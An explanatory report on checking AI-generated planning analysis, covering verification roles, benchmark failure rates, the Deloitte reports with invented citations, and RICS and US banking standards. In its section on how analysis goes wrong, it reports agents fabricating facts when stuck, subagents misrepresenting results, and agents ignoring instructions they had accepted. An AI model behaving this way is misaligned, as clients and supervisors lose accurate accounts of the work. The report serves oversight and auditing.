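# Supervising AI-Generated Analysis in Professional Planning: Documenting Assumptions and Auditing Outputs

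## What is AI-generated planning analysis, and who supervises it?

AI-generated analysis is any forecast, model, calculation, code or written finding that an AI system wholly or largely produces and a professional then uses in advice. Planning advice concerns future land use, transport, infrastructure, staffing or finance. For example, a professional might advise on how many school places a district will need in ten years, or whether a junction can carry the traffic from a new housing estate. Town planners, transport modellers, surveyors, actuaries and government analysts all give planning advice, and they are accountable for it even when an AI system produced the analysis.

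Computers have done the arithmetic in planning analysis for decades, but an analyst using a spreadsheet still chooses the data and method. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, can find data, write and run code, and draft the report from a single request. The analyst may then receive a finished result without having made, or even noticed, the choices behind it. Much of supervision is identifying those choices and checking them before anyone acts on the result.

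### Three kinds of output

An analyst fits a statistical or machine-learning model to past cases, then uses it to make predictions about new ones. A transport authority might fit a model to ten years of traffic counts, along with figures on jobs and housing, and use it to predict the flow through a junction in 2035. A checker can see the inputs, the outputs, and how well the model predicts past cases that weren't used to fit it. How much else they can see depends on the model. A simple regression attaches a number to each input, so a reader can ask whether a hundred new jobs would add as many car trips as the model estimates. A large neural network has millions of such numbers, and a planner can learn almost nothing from reading them.

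An AI agent builds an analysis step by step. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on mapping tasks adapted from questions on a forum for working map analysts. One task is to draw a 400-metre buffer around every census tract in New York City and compute the percentage of each buffered area that parks cover, a figure a planner might use to site the next park. The agent has to put the maps into the same coordinate system, draw the buffers, intersect them with the parks and calculate the percentages. The benchmark's reference solutions average 11.7 operations, and the longest takes 43.

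Another analyst can rerun this kind of analysis if someone saves the data files, the code and the log of each step. These records are less likely to show why the agent made each choice. As Pothuri and colleagues point out, a request for features inside a boundary does not specify whether to include features that touch the boundary. The agent has to pick one reading, and it may not flag that it did. An agent that also picks its own data can make more of these unflagged choices. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (2026), a survey of AI agents for cities, describes agents that select and retrieve map data, and the system in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) lets users query flood forecasts, population models and satellite data through one plain-language interface.

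A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text. In *Three Ways AI Can Be a Planner's Friend*, the American Planning Association (APA), the professional body for planners in the United States, gives the example of a planner using AI to condense hundreds of pages of new federal policy into a short memo. Such a memo leaves the least to inspect, because it contains no calculation to rerun and the same request may yield different wording the next day. The checker must compare the memo with the source documents claim by claim.

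That comparison catches unsupported statements better than it catches omissions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *EverydayBench*, a test of AI agents on everyday digital work. An agent had to collect official US wage figures for software developers and found that the statistics bureau counts them together with software testers. The agent left this out of the table and summary it delivered. Only the log of its work recorded the caveat, so someone reading just the summary would have assumed the figures covered developers alone.

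A single agent run can produce a fitted model, the script that fitted it and a memo about the results. Each needs its own check, because a script without errors doesn't show that the memo describes its output fairly.

### Correct, and fit for purpose

The vocabulary for these checks is older than current AI. In Britain, the main reference for it is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to quality in analysis. The first edition appeared in 2015, after a review of government modelling by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, and the 2025 edition added guidance on AI.

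Verification is checking that an analysis was carried out correctly and to its specification. Validation is checking that it is fit for its intended purpose. An analysis can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a council must decide whether to widen a junction. The specification requires a forecast of daily traffic in 2035, and an AI system forecasts 24,000 vehicles a day. A second analyst reruns the code, confirms the data and gets the same figure, so the forecast passes verification. But junctions jam in the busiest hour. If 8% of the day's traffic arrives in that hour, the junction must carry 1,920 vehicles; if 12% does, it must carry 2,880. The council cannot work out from the daily total which figure to plan for, so the forecast fails validation.

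AI makes some verification quick, because rerunning a script takes minutes, but it helps much less with validation. Somebody had to know what decision was pending to see that the council needed an hourly figure, and that information wasn't in the data or the code.

Assurance is the broader term for everything analysts and reviewers do to show that an analysis is fit for purpose, including the analyst's own tests, peer review and comparison with independent sources. The Government Analysis Function requires some assurance of every analysis, in proportion to its complexity and the risk involved.

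A black box model is one whose inner workings a checker cannot see or readily understand, so the checker must judge it largely by its inputs and outputs. AI models are usually black boxes, although some machine-learning models are not. A conventional model can also be one if its supplier keeps the formula secret. Because checkers cannot trace a black box's calculation line by line, the Government Analysis Function puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having subject experts validate the outputs.

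The language model inside a coding agent is a black box, but the script it writes may be readable. A checker can verify that script as if a junior colleague had written it, without seeing how the model arrived at it. If the script calls a large neural network, the checker can examine only the inputs and outputs of that part.

### Who answers for the work

The AQuA Book divides an analytical project among four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis, sets out what it must do and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the approach, agrees it with the commissioner, does the work and makes the first checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds any others that seem necessary, reports errors to the analyst, and confirms to the approver that the work is sound and properly documented. The approver scrutinises the analyst's and assurer's work and signs it off. For the junction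 forecast, the commissioner might be the council's head of transport, the analyst a modeller on her staff, the assurer a modeller from another team and the approver the chief analyst.

A team can fill any of these roles, but one individual has overall accountability for each. One person may hold several roles on a quick or simple job, but even then the analyst and the assurer must be different people. How independent the assurer needs to be depends on the stakes. A colleague may be enough for a minor calculation, while complex work behind a major decision may call for an outside reviewer.

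The book treats AI as a type of model that an analyst uses and gives it no role of its own. An AI agent doesn't fit that description well, because it can design an approach, carry it out and test the result, which is most of what the book lists under "analyst". But the agent cannot be accountable for the work, because the book places accountability on an individual. Some of the analyst's duties also presuppose a person, such as agreeing the approach with the commissioner or answering the approver's challenge. The workable reading is that the agent does the analyst's work and a named analyst stays responsible for it. A department that hires a contractor remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements, and the same should apply when it uses AI software.

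On this reading, a planner who writes the request, reads the agent's output and corrects it has acted as the analyst. However careful her reading, it is the analyst's own check, and somebody else still has to do the formal one. A second AI system cannot be the assurer for the same reason that the agent cannot be the analyst, though an assurer may well use one as a tool. The Government Analysis Function does not state any of this, because its guidance on AI covers models and not agents, but it follows fairly directly from the roles.

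### How planners use AI now

The APA keeps a public database of AI use in planning and local government. In September 2026 it held more than 70 cases from the United States and abroad, most of them concerning permitting and development or transportation, according to APA's *Making Sense of Emerging Practice*. Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a month-long online forum for its 2050 plan and used machine learning to condense residents' many comments into a form planners could use. Hawaii's transport department is distributing 1,300 cameras to volunteer drivers, and an AI system will analyse the footage to determine which roads are most dangerous and most in need of maintenance. In Irvine, California, robots travel the sidewalks and record trip hazards and changes of grade that could make them inaccessible to disabled people. Hawaii's system needs much more supervision than Irvine's because it produces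 the assessment of the roads itself, whereas Irvine's robots collect data for city staff to analyse.

The database shows the range of uses but not how common each one is. It draws on public information, so it will not include a planner's use of a chatbot to draft a committee report, and APA acknowledges that many pilots and internal tools go undocumented.

Surveys come closer, but none from 2026 appears to cover planners alone. The largest in a related field, by Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), collected 3,148 responses from surveyors and other professionals worldwide in the first quarter of the year.

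| RICS survey, early 2026 | Construction | Commercial property |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | about two-thirds | over three-quarters |
| Early-stage pilots | 39% | 39% |
| Regular use in specific processes | 19% | 29% |
| Widespread or full use | 4% | 6% |

Policy researchers report heavier personal use. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a US body, received 322 responses to its *2026 AI Survey* (2026) in April and May. According to PolicyViz's breakdown (2026), 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and a third used one daily. The association recruited respondents through social media, its newsletter and email, so keen users may be over-represented. Arup's 2025 survey, *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure*, includes city planners and found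 that 36% of respondents used AI daily. However, that figure combines planners with engineers and architects, and Arup, the consultancy that commissioned the survey, sells design services to the same sector.

The RICS figures and the policy researchers' figures are compatible, because an individual can use a chatbot every day in an organisation that has nothing beyond a pilot. In a March 2026 update, APA described many public agencies as suffering from "pilot paralysis", in which small experiments never grow for lack of money. In such agencies, staff who routinely use AI on their own probably pass a good deal of its analysis to decision-makers before their employer has assigned anyone to check it.

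Planning offices also receive AI-generated material from outside. Duck (2026) reports in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* that developers use AI to help draft planning statements and collate environmental assessments, residents use it to generate objections, and local authorities use it to process the resulting cases. A planning officer may therefore have to judge an analysis without access to the log, the code or the person who wrote the request.

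### What agents can do unaided

The best current agents can turn a clear request into finished files in under ten minutes on average, and the work is fully satisfactory about half the time. In tests that Huang and colleagues published in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 54.55% of 77 tasks. The top score was the same on analysis tasks, but there were only 11 of these, so it represents six passes. Most faults in the leading agents' work were small, and the most frequent fault in their research was claiming more than the cited page supported. On map analysis, Pothuri and colleagues found that the best agent fully solved 32.7% of 349 tasks and that many of its failures were close to the right answer. This figure is better read as a low estimate for today's agents, because the tests were run in July 2026 on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and every model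 failed some tasks, possibly because of problems with the tasks themselves.

People still have to confirm the data, supply the local rules and weigh the evidence. *CODA-BENCH* (June 2026) tested coding agents on large collections of similar files, and even the best failed to identify the correct data in nearly 20% of tasks. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), Deng, Zhu and colleagues tested 25 language models on planning questions and found them useful for synthesis and broad analysis but unreliable on local regulations and conflicts between values. The researchers suggest that the weakness may be structural, but testing one generation of models cannot establish that.

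The evidence on how AI agents weigh results comes from neuroimaging, in *NIBench* (2026). Agents obtained reproducible numbers and then had to judge which scientific claims those numbers supported. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each made 29 errors, but 18 of Claude's were overconfident, while 22 of GPT-6 Astra's were overcautious. This difference matters to a planner deciding how firmly to word a recommendation.

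## How does AI-generated analysis go wrong?

AI-generated analysis can go wrong in its sources, its data, its calculations, the question it answers, or an agent's description of its own work. A fluent, well-formatted report can contain any of these faults.

### Invented sources

A language model writes by choosing likely next words. References all have much the same form, so a model can easily produce one with real researchers, a real journal and a title on the right subject, even though nobody wrote the paper. Researchers call this a hallucination. An agent that searches the web can copy a genuine reference instead, but may still cite it for a claim the source doesn't support.

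Two reports that the consultancy Deloitte delivered to governments cited invented sources. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The job included checking the system's code against legislation, according to a document from Australia's Department of Finance, so the client needed the legal material to be right. The resulting *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) came out in July.

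Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found apparently AI-generated errors in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report credited a professor of constitutional law with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). It also cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted words that a Federal Court judge never wrote. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge counted up to 20 errors and thought the misquoted judgment was more serious than the invented scholarship because it misstated the law to a government relying on the report.

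The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, but the firm did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to the trade publication CFO Dive, or about 22% of the fee. Deloitte wrote that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

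The second case is a 526-page health staffing plan, for which Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. It was published in May 2025 and, according to CTV News, was meant to guide ten years of hiring. In November, Justin Brake reported in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that at least four of the plan's citations were to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. One was cited for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, who was listed as a co-author, told Brake that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. Another invented paper was cited for the claim that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy.

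Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan. The firm was correcting those citations and stood by its recommendations, but it did not answer questions about a refund (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). The province asked Deloitte itself to review the whole document (The Independent, *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*). In August 2026, the province's accounting regulator said it could not investigate the firm (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

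Deloitte gave much the same defence in both countries, saying that the citations were wrong but the findings stood. How far that holds depends on what each citation supported. The Newfoundland plan also cited a nonexistent paper for the claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. Few readers would dispute that claim, so deleting the reference changes little. The claims about cost matter more because a government might use them to choose between retention bonuses and overseas recruitment. Without the invented papers, readers have only the consultant's word for those claims. They may still be true, but correcting the reference list doesn't establish that.

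### Data misread, dropped or wrongly joined

Planning data rarely come in one clean table. To count the homes completed on approved sites, an analyst may have to match a planning register against a building-control database. The usual join keeps only the rows whose reference numbers match. If a reference number has a letter O in one table and a zero in the other, the join drops that row without an error message and the total comes out too low.

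*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this problem. The researchers swapped similar-looking characters in the award numbers in a set of US federal spending records. When they warned the agents about the corruption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls (commands to a database or other program) per attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without the warning, the averages fell to 39.4 and 22.7, and the agents never discovered the corruption and returned wrong answers. A supervisor who took the fewer calls as a sign of an easy task would have been misled.

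Searching text causes similar problems. The agents in this test mostly extracted facts by matching patterns of characters. In a set of cancer records, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so the agent mislabelled patients' sex. A search of planning decisions for "approved" would also match "not approved". *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) lists two related faults in agents that analyse tables of text: they leave some rows unprocessed, and they apply keyword rules where the task requires a judgement about meaning. For example, a keyword count could record a resident's comment, "I would support this if it were half the height", as support for the scheme.

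An agent may also read the wrong file. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) classifies the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, gave to questions about real-world tables. Choosing the wrong table, such as one for a different year, accounted for 4.3% of them. Misapplying the data dictionary, which explains what each column means, accounted for 3.9%, and errors in cleaning or reshaping the data accounted for 23.2%.

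### Code that runs but computes the wrong quantity

A program that calculates the wrong thing finishes normally, without the error message that a syntax error would produce. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent had to find the average rating for a decade in a database of book reviews. The agent averaged each book's ratings and then averaged those averages, so a book with two reviews counted as much as a book with two thousand.

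The same mistake could badly distort a parking forecast. Suppose 1,000 households in one ward own an average of two cars each, and 9,000 households in another own an average of one. Averaging the two ward averages gives 1.5 cars per household, or 15,000 cars in total. The households actually own 11,000 cars, or 1.1 each. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, and either result is a plausible car-ownership rate.

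Sometimes the plan is right but the code doesn't carry it out. In another attempt on the book data, an agent wrote a search for four-digit publication years that also picked up digits from ISBNs, the long numbers that identify books. The resulting column of years looked plausible, but some of its values were fragments of ISBNs.

### A sound method applied to the wrong question

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) calls misreading the target of an analysis a scope error. The junction forecast in Section 1 is an example, because it gave a correct daily total when the council needed an hourly one. A scope error can occur at the first request or develop over a long session as the question changes.

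*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of about 33 related requests. Some requests permanently changed a definition, some changed it for a single what-if calculation, and others restored an earlier version. Agents did best when setting up an analysis, worse when updating it, worse still when trying a what-if, and worst when returning to an earlier version. For example, a transport modeller might ask for a traffic forecast with half the planned parking, then ask the agent to return to the original scheme. If the agent keeps the reduced parking, its next forecast may be calculated correctly but for the wrong scheme.

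Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw a question change in a different way. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all of the engineering: they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and request a more readable draft. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

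One of the questions was how to build a tool that detects when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial changes to the data. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such tool could exist. Viet Nguyen, the original author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had evidence only about its own few attempts but drew a conclusion about every possible one. AI reviewers had pointed out much the same weakness, but the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. A planning agent would make the same mistake if it tested one small dataset, found no link between bus frequency and car ownership, and reported that better buses don't reduce car ownership.

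The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, a rerun of the data-change question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures. Original research is harder than most planning analysis, so the rejections don't predict how an agent would do on a housing forecast. They are better evidence that competent engineering can lead to an unsupported conclusion.

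### A report that misstates the work

An agent's closing summary is generated text and may not match the log. *AgentGym2* (2026), a test of agents on realistic tasks, includes a category of failure called guessing or fabrication, in which an agent gets stuck, supplies a fact or answer from memory or unrelated material, and continues as if it had found one. Later steps may follow correctly from the invented fact.

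Kirgis and colleagues measured misreporting by reading the logs of experiments in which a main agent delegated tasks to subagents. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The researchers found no sign that the main agents hid or distorted experiments to make the papers look better. If anything, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This is fairly reassuring, but it comes from a handful of runs in which the main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents.

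The agents were much less reliable about following instructions. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both exceeded the page limit, and only one used the paid review service the researchers had provided. The agents acknowledged some of these rules early on but later ignored them. A supervisor therefore can't treat the original request, or the agent's acceptance of it, as a record of what the agent did.

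### Measured error rates

Ma and colleagues designed their test, the Data Agent Benchmark, after interviewing staff at six companies that were building agents to answer questions from company data. It contains 104 questions. Each requires the agent to combine at least two databases, and also to reconcile mismatched identifiers or extract facts from free text. A script compares the agent's response with a known correct answer. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, answered correctly on 57% of attempts. Results varied widely between datasets:

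| Correct answers per attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| US federal spending | 34% | 50% | 40% |
| Civic projects | 32% | 20% | 34% |
| Patents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 17 datasets | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The questions about civic projects are closest to a planner's work. In one, agents must list the capital projects that are in design and have more than $500,000 in funding, according to each project's most recent report. No agent answered more than about a third of such questions correctly.

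These scores could overstate or understate how often a planning office would see failures. The researchers deliberately damaged clean public data, so an office with well-kept records might see fewer. But the script counts any response that contains the correct answer as correct, even if it also contains false statements, and a planning committee would not accept such a response.

Faulty implementation was the most common error. GPT-5, used as a judge, attributed 57% of wrong answers to it, 31% to a bad plan and 11% to the wrong choice of data. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% to implementation and 42% to planning, so the gap between these two types of error is uncertain. Both judges found that agents usually chose the right data and made their mistakes afterwards.

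*LongDS-Bench* measures how accurately AI models answer requests over a longer piece of work. Its 68 tasks come from public data-analysis notebooks and contain 2,225 requests in total. An AI judge marks each answer right or wrong against a reference, and it agreed with human auditors 93% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 48.45%. Average accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last.

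In the largest group of errors, the step itself was correct but used a wrong result from earlier. One early mistake can therefore make many later answers wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that agents make new mistakes more and more often. Agents also did less work per request as the session went on, which Xu and colleagues suggest may make early errors harder to detect.

Small risks add up quickly over a multi-step analysis. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a twelve-step analysis without a mistake about 54% of the time. The models in both benchmarks predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do better.

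### What shows on reading

A reader with the finished report can spot some of these failures. Others leave no trace on the page.

| Failure | What a careful reader may notice | What it takes to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A title outside the author's field, or a link to an unrelated article | Looking for the source and reading it |
| Dropped or mismatched data | A total far from a familiar figure | Counting rows before and after each join |
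| Wrong quantity | An implausible value, or a fault in the code if the reader can follow it | Recalculating from the raw data |
| Wrong question | A result for a different place, period or scenario | Comparing the analysis with the decision it serves |
| Misreported work | Often nothing | Comparing the report with the log and files |

To check a figure, someone has to start from the request and the raw data and work it out separately. Rerunning the script isn't enough, because a script that mistakenly averages the ward averages will give 1.5 cars per household every time it runs on the same data.

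Asking the agent to start afresh may not produce a correct answer, even after several attempts. When Ma and colleagues gave each agent five attempts at a question, the best agent produced at least one correct answer for 70% of questions, averaged across the datasets. For the other 30%, a supervisor comparing all five answers would have found none correct. Even when one was correct, the supervisor would still have needed some way to recognise it.

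### Human analysts make errors too

People were making mistakes in spreadsheets long before AI agents existed. Raymond Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, revised 2008) brought together audits of 113 working spreadsheets, which had found errors in 88% of them. Powell, Baker and Lawson, in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), audited 50 more and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. Even a low error rate per cell can mean that most large spreadsheets contain errors. If 1% of formulas are wrong and the errors are independent, a model with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

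The 88% figure for faulty spreadsheets can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 43% failure rate, so the two don't show that agents are twice as reliable as people. A spreadsheet counts as faulty if it contains any error, even one that doesn't affect the result, whereas the benchmark counts only wrong final answers. Giving analysts and agents the same tasks would provide better evidence, but the main results of both benchmarks compare AI models only with each other.

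Database benchmarks offer a closer comparison, because human annotators wrote the questions and reference answers for the kind of task that agents now attempt. Ma and colleagues cite annotation error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in two widely used collections. These errors can include unclear questions as well as wrong answers, so the rates do not directly measure how often people fail at the task. They show that people also find this work difficult, and that a benchmark's answer key needs checking too.

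The comparison is a good reason not to assume that an analysis is sound because a person did it, but a weaker reason to check AI-generated analysis no more than before. An analyst may copy a formula into the wrong row but rarely invents a journal article and credits it to a living researcher, so many review routines assume that cited works exist. An analyst can also usually explain where a figure came from. And because an AI agent works faster, a department that goes from one analysis a week to ten will have more errors to find even if the error rate stays the same.

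## What do practice standards require?

Whether anyone has to look for those errors depends on where the analyst works and which professional body they belong to. A British government analyst must have someone else check the work. A chartered surveyor must tell the client in advance about any AI system that will materially affect the service, but may check its output without a second reviewer. In the United States, the main guidance for banks on managing models does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

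### British government analysts

The AQuA Book grew out of a review of the quality of government analysis, led by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior official in the Treasury. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its competition to run trains on the InterCity West Coast line after finding mistakes in its own modelling. The government then commissioned the review, as Beeley notes in *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government*. The 2025 edition of the book follows an analysis from scoping to sign-off and has new sections on uncertainty and black box models, according to *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025), by the Government Actuary's Department.

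The Government Analysis Function uses "shall" for a requirement that applies in all circumstances. "Should" marks a recommendation that analysts must follow or explain why they did not. The requirements are fairly few and include the two rules from Section 1, on assuring every analysis and keeping the analyst and the assurer separate. Every analysis shall have user documentation, even if its only user is the analyst who wrote it. The analyst shall describe the limits on how the analysis can be used, and the approver shall review the evidence that someone has checked the analysis.

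Much of the rest, including keeping an assumptions log, is worded as "should". A department could therefore forecast demand for school places without a log if it explained why, but it would still need a separate assurer.

AI makes this rule harder to satisfy. An analyst with an agent can now do alone what once needed a small team, and someone on that team could have been the assurer. The book suggests several places to find an assurer, such as another department, a university or the Government Actuary's Department. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, has a small team that reviews analysis from across the organisation, including a sample of its most important models. Urgent work follows separate guidance when there isn't time for every step.

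For black box models, the commissioner and the analyst should begin by discussing whether one is appropriate, given data protection law, staff skills and the tests it will need. At the end, the approver is responsible for signing off that the team has addressed the risks and ethical questions. The steps in between mostly suit a model that an analyst trains and tests on the department's own data. The book's definition of AI includes generative AI, but the book barely discusses it. Much of the advice does not apply to a planner who asks a chatbot to condense a policy document, because the planner has no training data to split and no model to recalibrate.

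The book is guidance, so its "shall" has less legal force than the word suggests. Under the government's functional standard for analysis, departments "should" follow the book, which on a strict reading makes each "shall" in it a recommendation. However, Treasury rules make one official in each department, the accounting officer, accountable for having proper assurance processes. The book sets no penalty for breaking its rules, so the pressure to comply comes from auditors, Parliament and publicity. After the Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, it reviewed the failure internally, then commissioned and published an independent review.

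Local councils are outside this chain of accountability. The Government Analysis Function would like analysts everywhere to use the book, but the council that commissioned the junction forecast in Section 1 could ignore it. Most British public-sector town planners work for councils, so for them the rule on separate assurers is good practice that their employer can choose to adopt.

### Surveyors

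RICS has gone further than any other body discussed here in regulating AI specifically. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies worldwide to its members and the firms it regulates. Members have to comply with every requirement that uses the word "must". If local law conflicts with the standard, the law prevails, but the member has to record the conflict and report it to RICS.

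RICS considers its standards when deciding whether a member acted competently, and a court is likely to do so too. A client suing over a bad valuation could therefore use a missing record as evidence against the surveyor. *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, identifies consequences for professional indemnity insurers, which pay when a firm loses such a claim.

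The standard applies only to AI outputs that have a material impact on the surveying service. A firm has to ask whether an output could influence the service and, if so, how. Suppose a surveyor advising on a housing site uses one AI tool to correct the spelling in her report and another to summarise forty leases, and she relies on the summaries when she writes her opinion. The spelling corrections probably don't meet the test, but the summaries do, as Pullinger and Rowlands give almost the same case as an example.

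The firm applies this test itself. If it finds a material impact, it must record the decision and its reasons, but the standard requires no record if the firm finds none. A firm that wrongly decides its use of AI is immaterial can therefore avoid the other duties and leave no record of that decision for RICS to inspect.

Once a system passes the test, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the job, considering the alternatives, the environmental impact, and the risks of error and bias. One standing policy can cover repeated uses, so a firm doesn't need a new assessment for every site. The firm must also keep a register of its material AI systems that lists each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. The register doesn't have to include the version, so an entry would still be accurate if the supplier replaced the underlying model between reviews.

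A separate risk register must cover at least bias, erroneous outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what happens to information the firm enters into the system. Each risk needs an estimate of likelihood and impact, a plan for managing it, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who make the firm's decisions about AI must update the register at least quarterly.

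Before buying a material system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about the training data and any known gaps in it, legal compliance, permissions for personal data, environmental impact, who took part in the development, and the supplier's liability. A small surveying practice has little power to make a large AI company answer. If the answers are poor, the firm must enter the resulting risks in its register, but it may still buy the system. It must also record how far the system has been tested for fitness for purpose, though it can meet this requirement by truthfully recording that nobody has tested it.

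Before using a material AI system, a firm must tell the client in writing when it will use the system and for what purpose. The contract must identify the parts of the service that involve AI and explain how to contest its use, how to seek redress and whether the client can opt out. Clients can also ask for written information about the system's limitations and the checks the firm made before using it. Before uploading private or confidential data to an AI system, a firm must get express written consent from the people affected and take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable.

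Finally, a named surveyor must accept responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough to use. This can be the surveyor who ran the system. RICS requires professional scepticism but not review by a second person, so its standard is weaker than the AQuA Book on independence. It is much stronger on disclosure. It also covers generative AI, because its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce content. The standard deliberately leaves out technical detail. *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) presents it as a standard of conduct that RICS will review regularly as the technology changes.

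### US banks and effective challenge

Banks depend on models to forecast losses and plan their finances, and US regulators have published guidance on supervising those models since 2011. The Federal Reserve called the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on the subject.

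The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, this means critical analysis by experts who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. The AQuA Book's assurer has the first two qualities, but the book is less explicit about the third. Suppose a junior modeller notices that an agent has forecast daily traffic when the decision depends on the peak hour, and her director sends the forecast to committee anyway. Her review was competent and independent, but it wasn't an effective challenge because she lacked the standing to get the forecast changed.

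The guidance ties scrutiny to a model's materiality, which reflects how much depends on its output and what the bank uses it for. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank needs a model urgently, sound practice is to warn users of its limitations and perhaps restrict how they use it.

The Federal Reserve says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

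The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers only part of many AI-generated analyses. If an agent finds data on past loans, fits a regression to predict defaults and writes a memo for the board, the guidance covers the regression, because that is a conventional statistical model whoever wrote it, but not the agent's choice of data or its memo. Several of the faults described in Section 2, such as reading the wrong file or overstating a result, arise in the parts it doesn't cover. The agencies leave each bank to set controls for those parts under its own risk management. In April they also planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI.

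### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general and does not mean that a system outperforms people.

The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, data governance, testing, documentation and independent challenge. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

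That comparison needs care in planning, where AI systems mostly draft and calculate and rarely act. A council may still allocate land for thousands of homes because of a housing forecast that a model drafted. The framework allows for this, since examiners are to consider the consequences of an unfit output as well as an unfit action. A planning office that borrowed the framework would need to classify each use of AI by the decision it informs rather than by what the software can do unaided.

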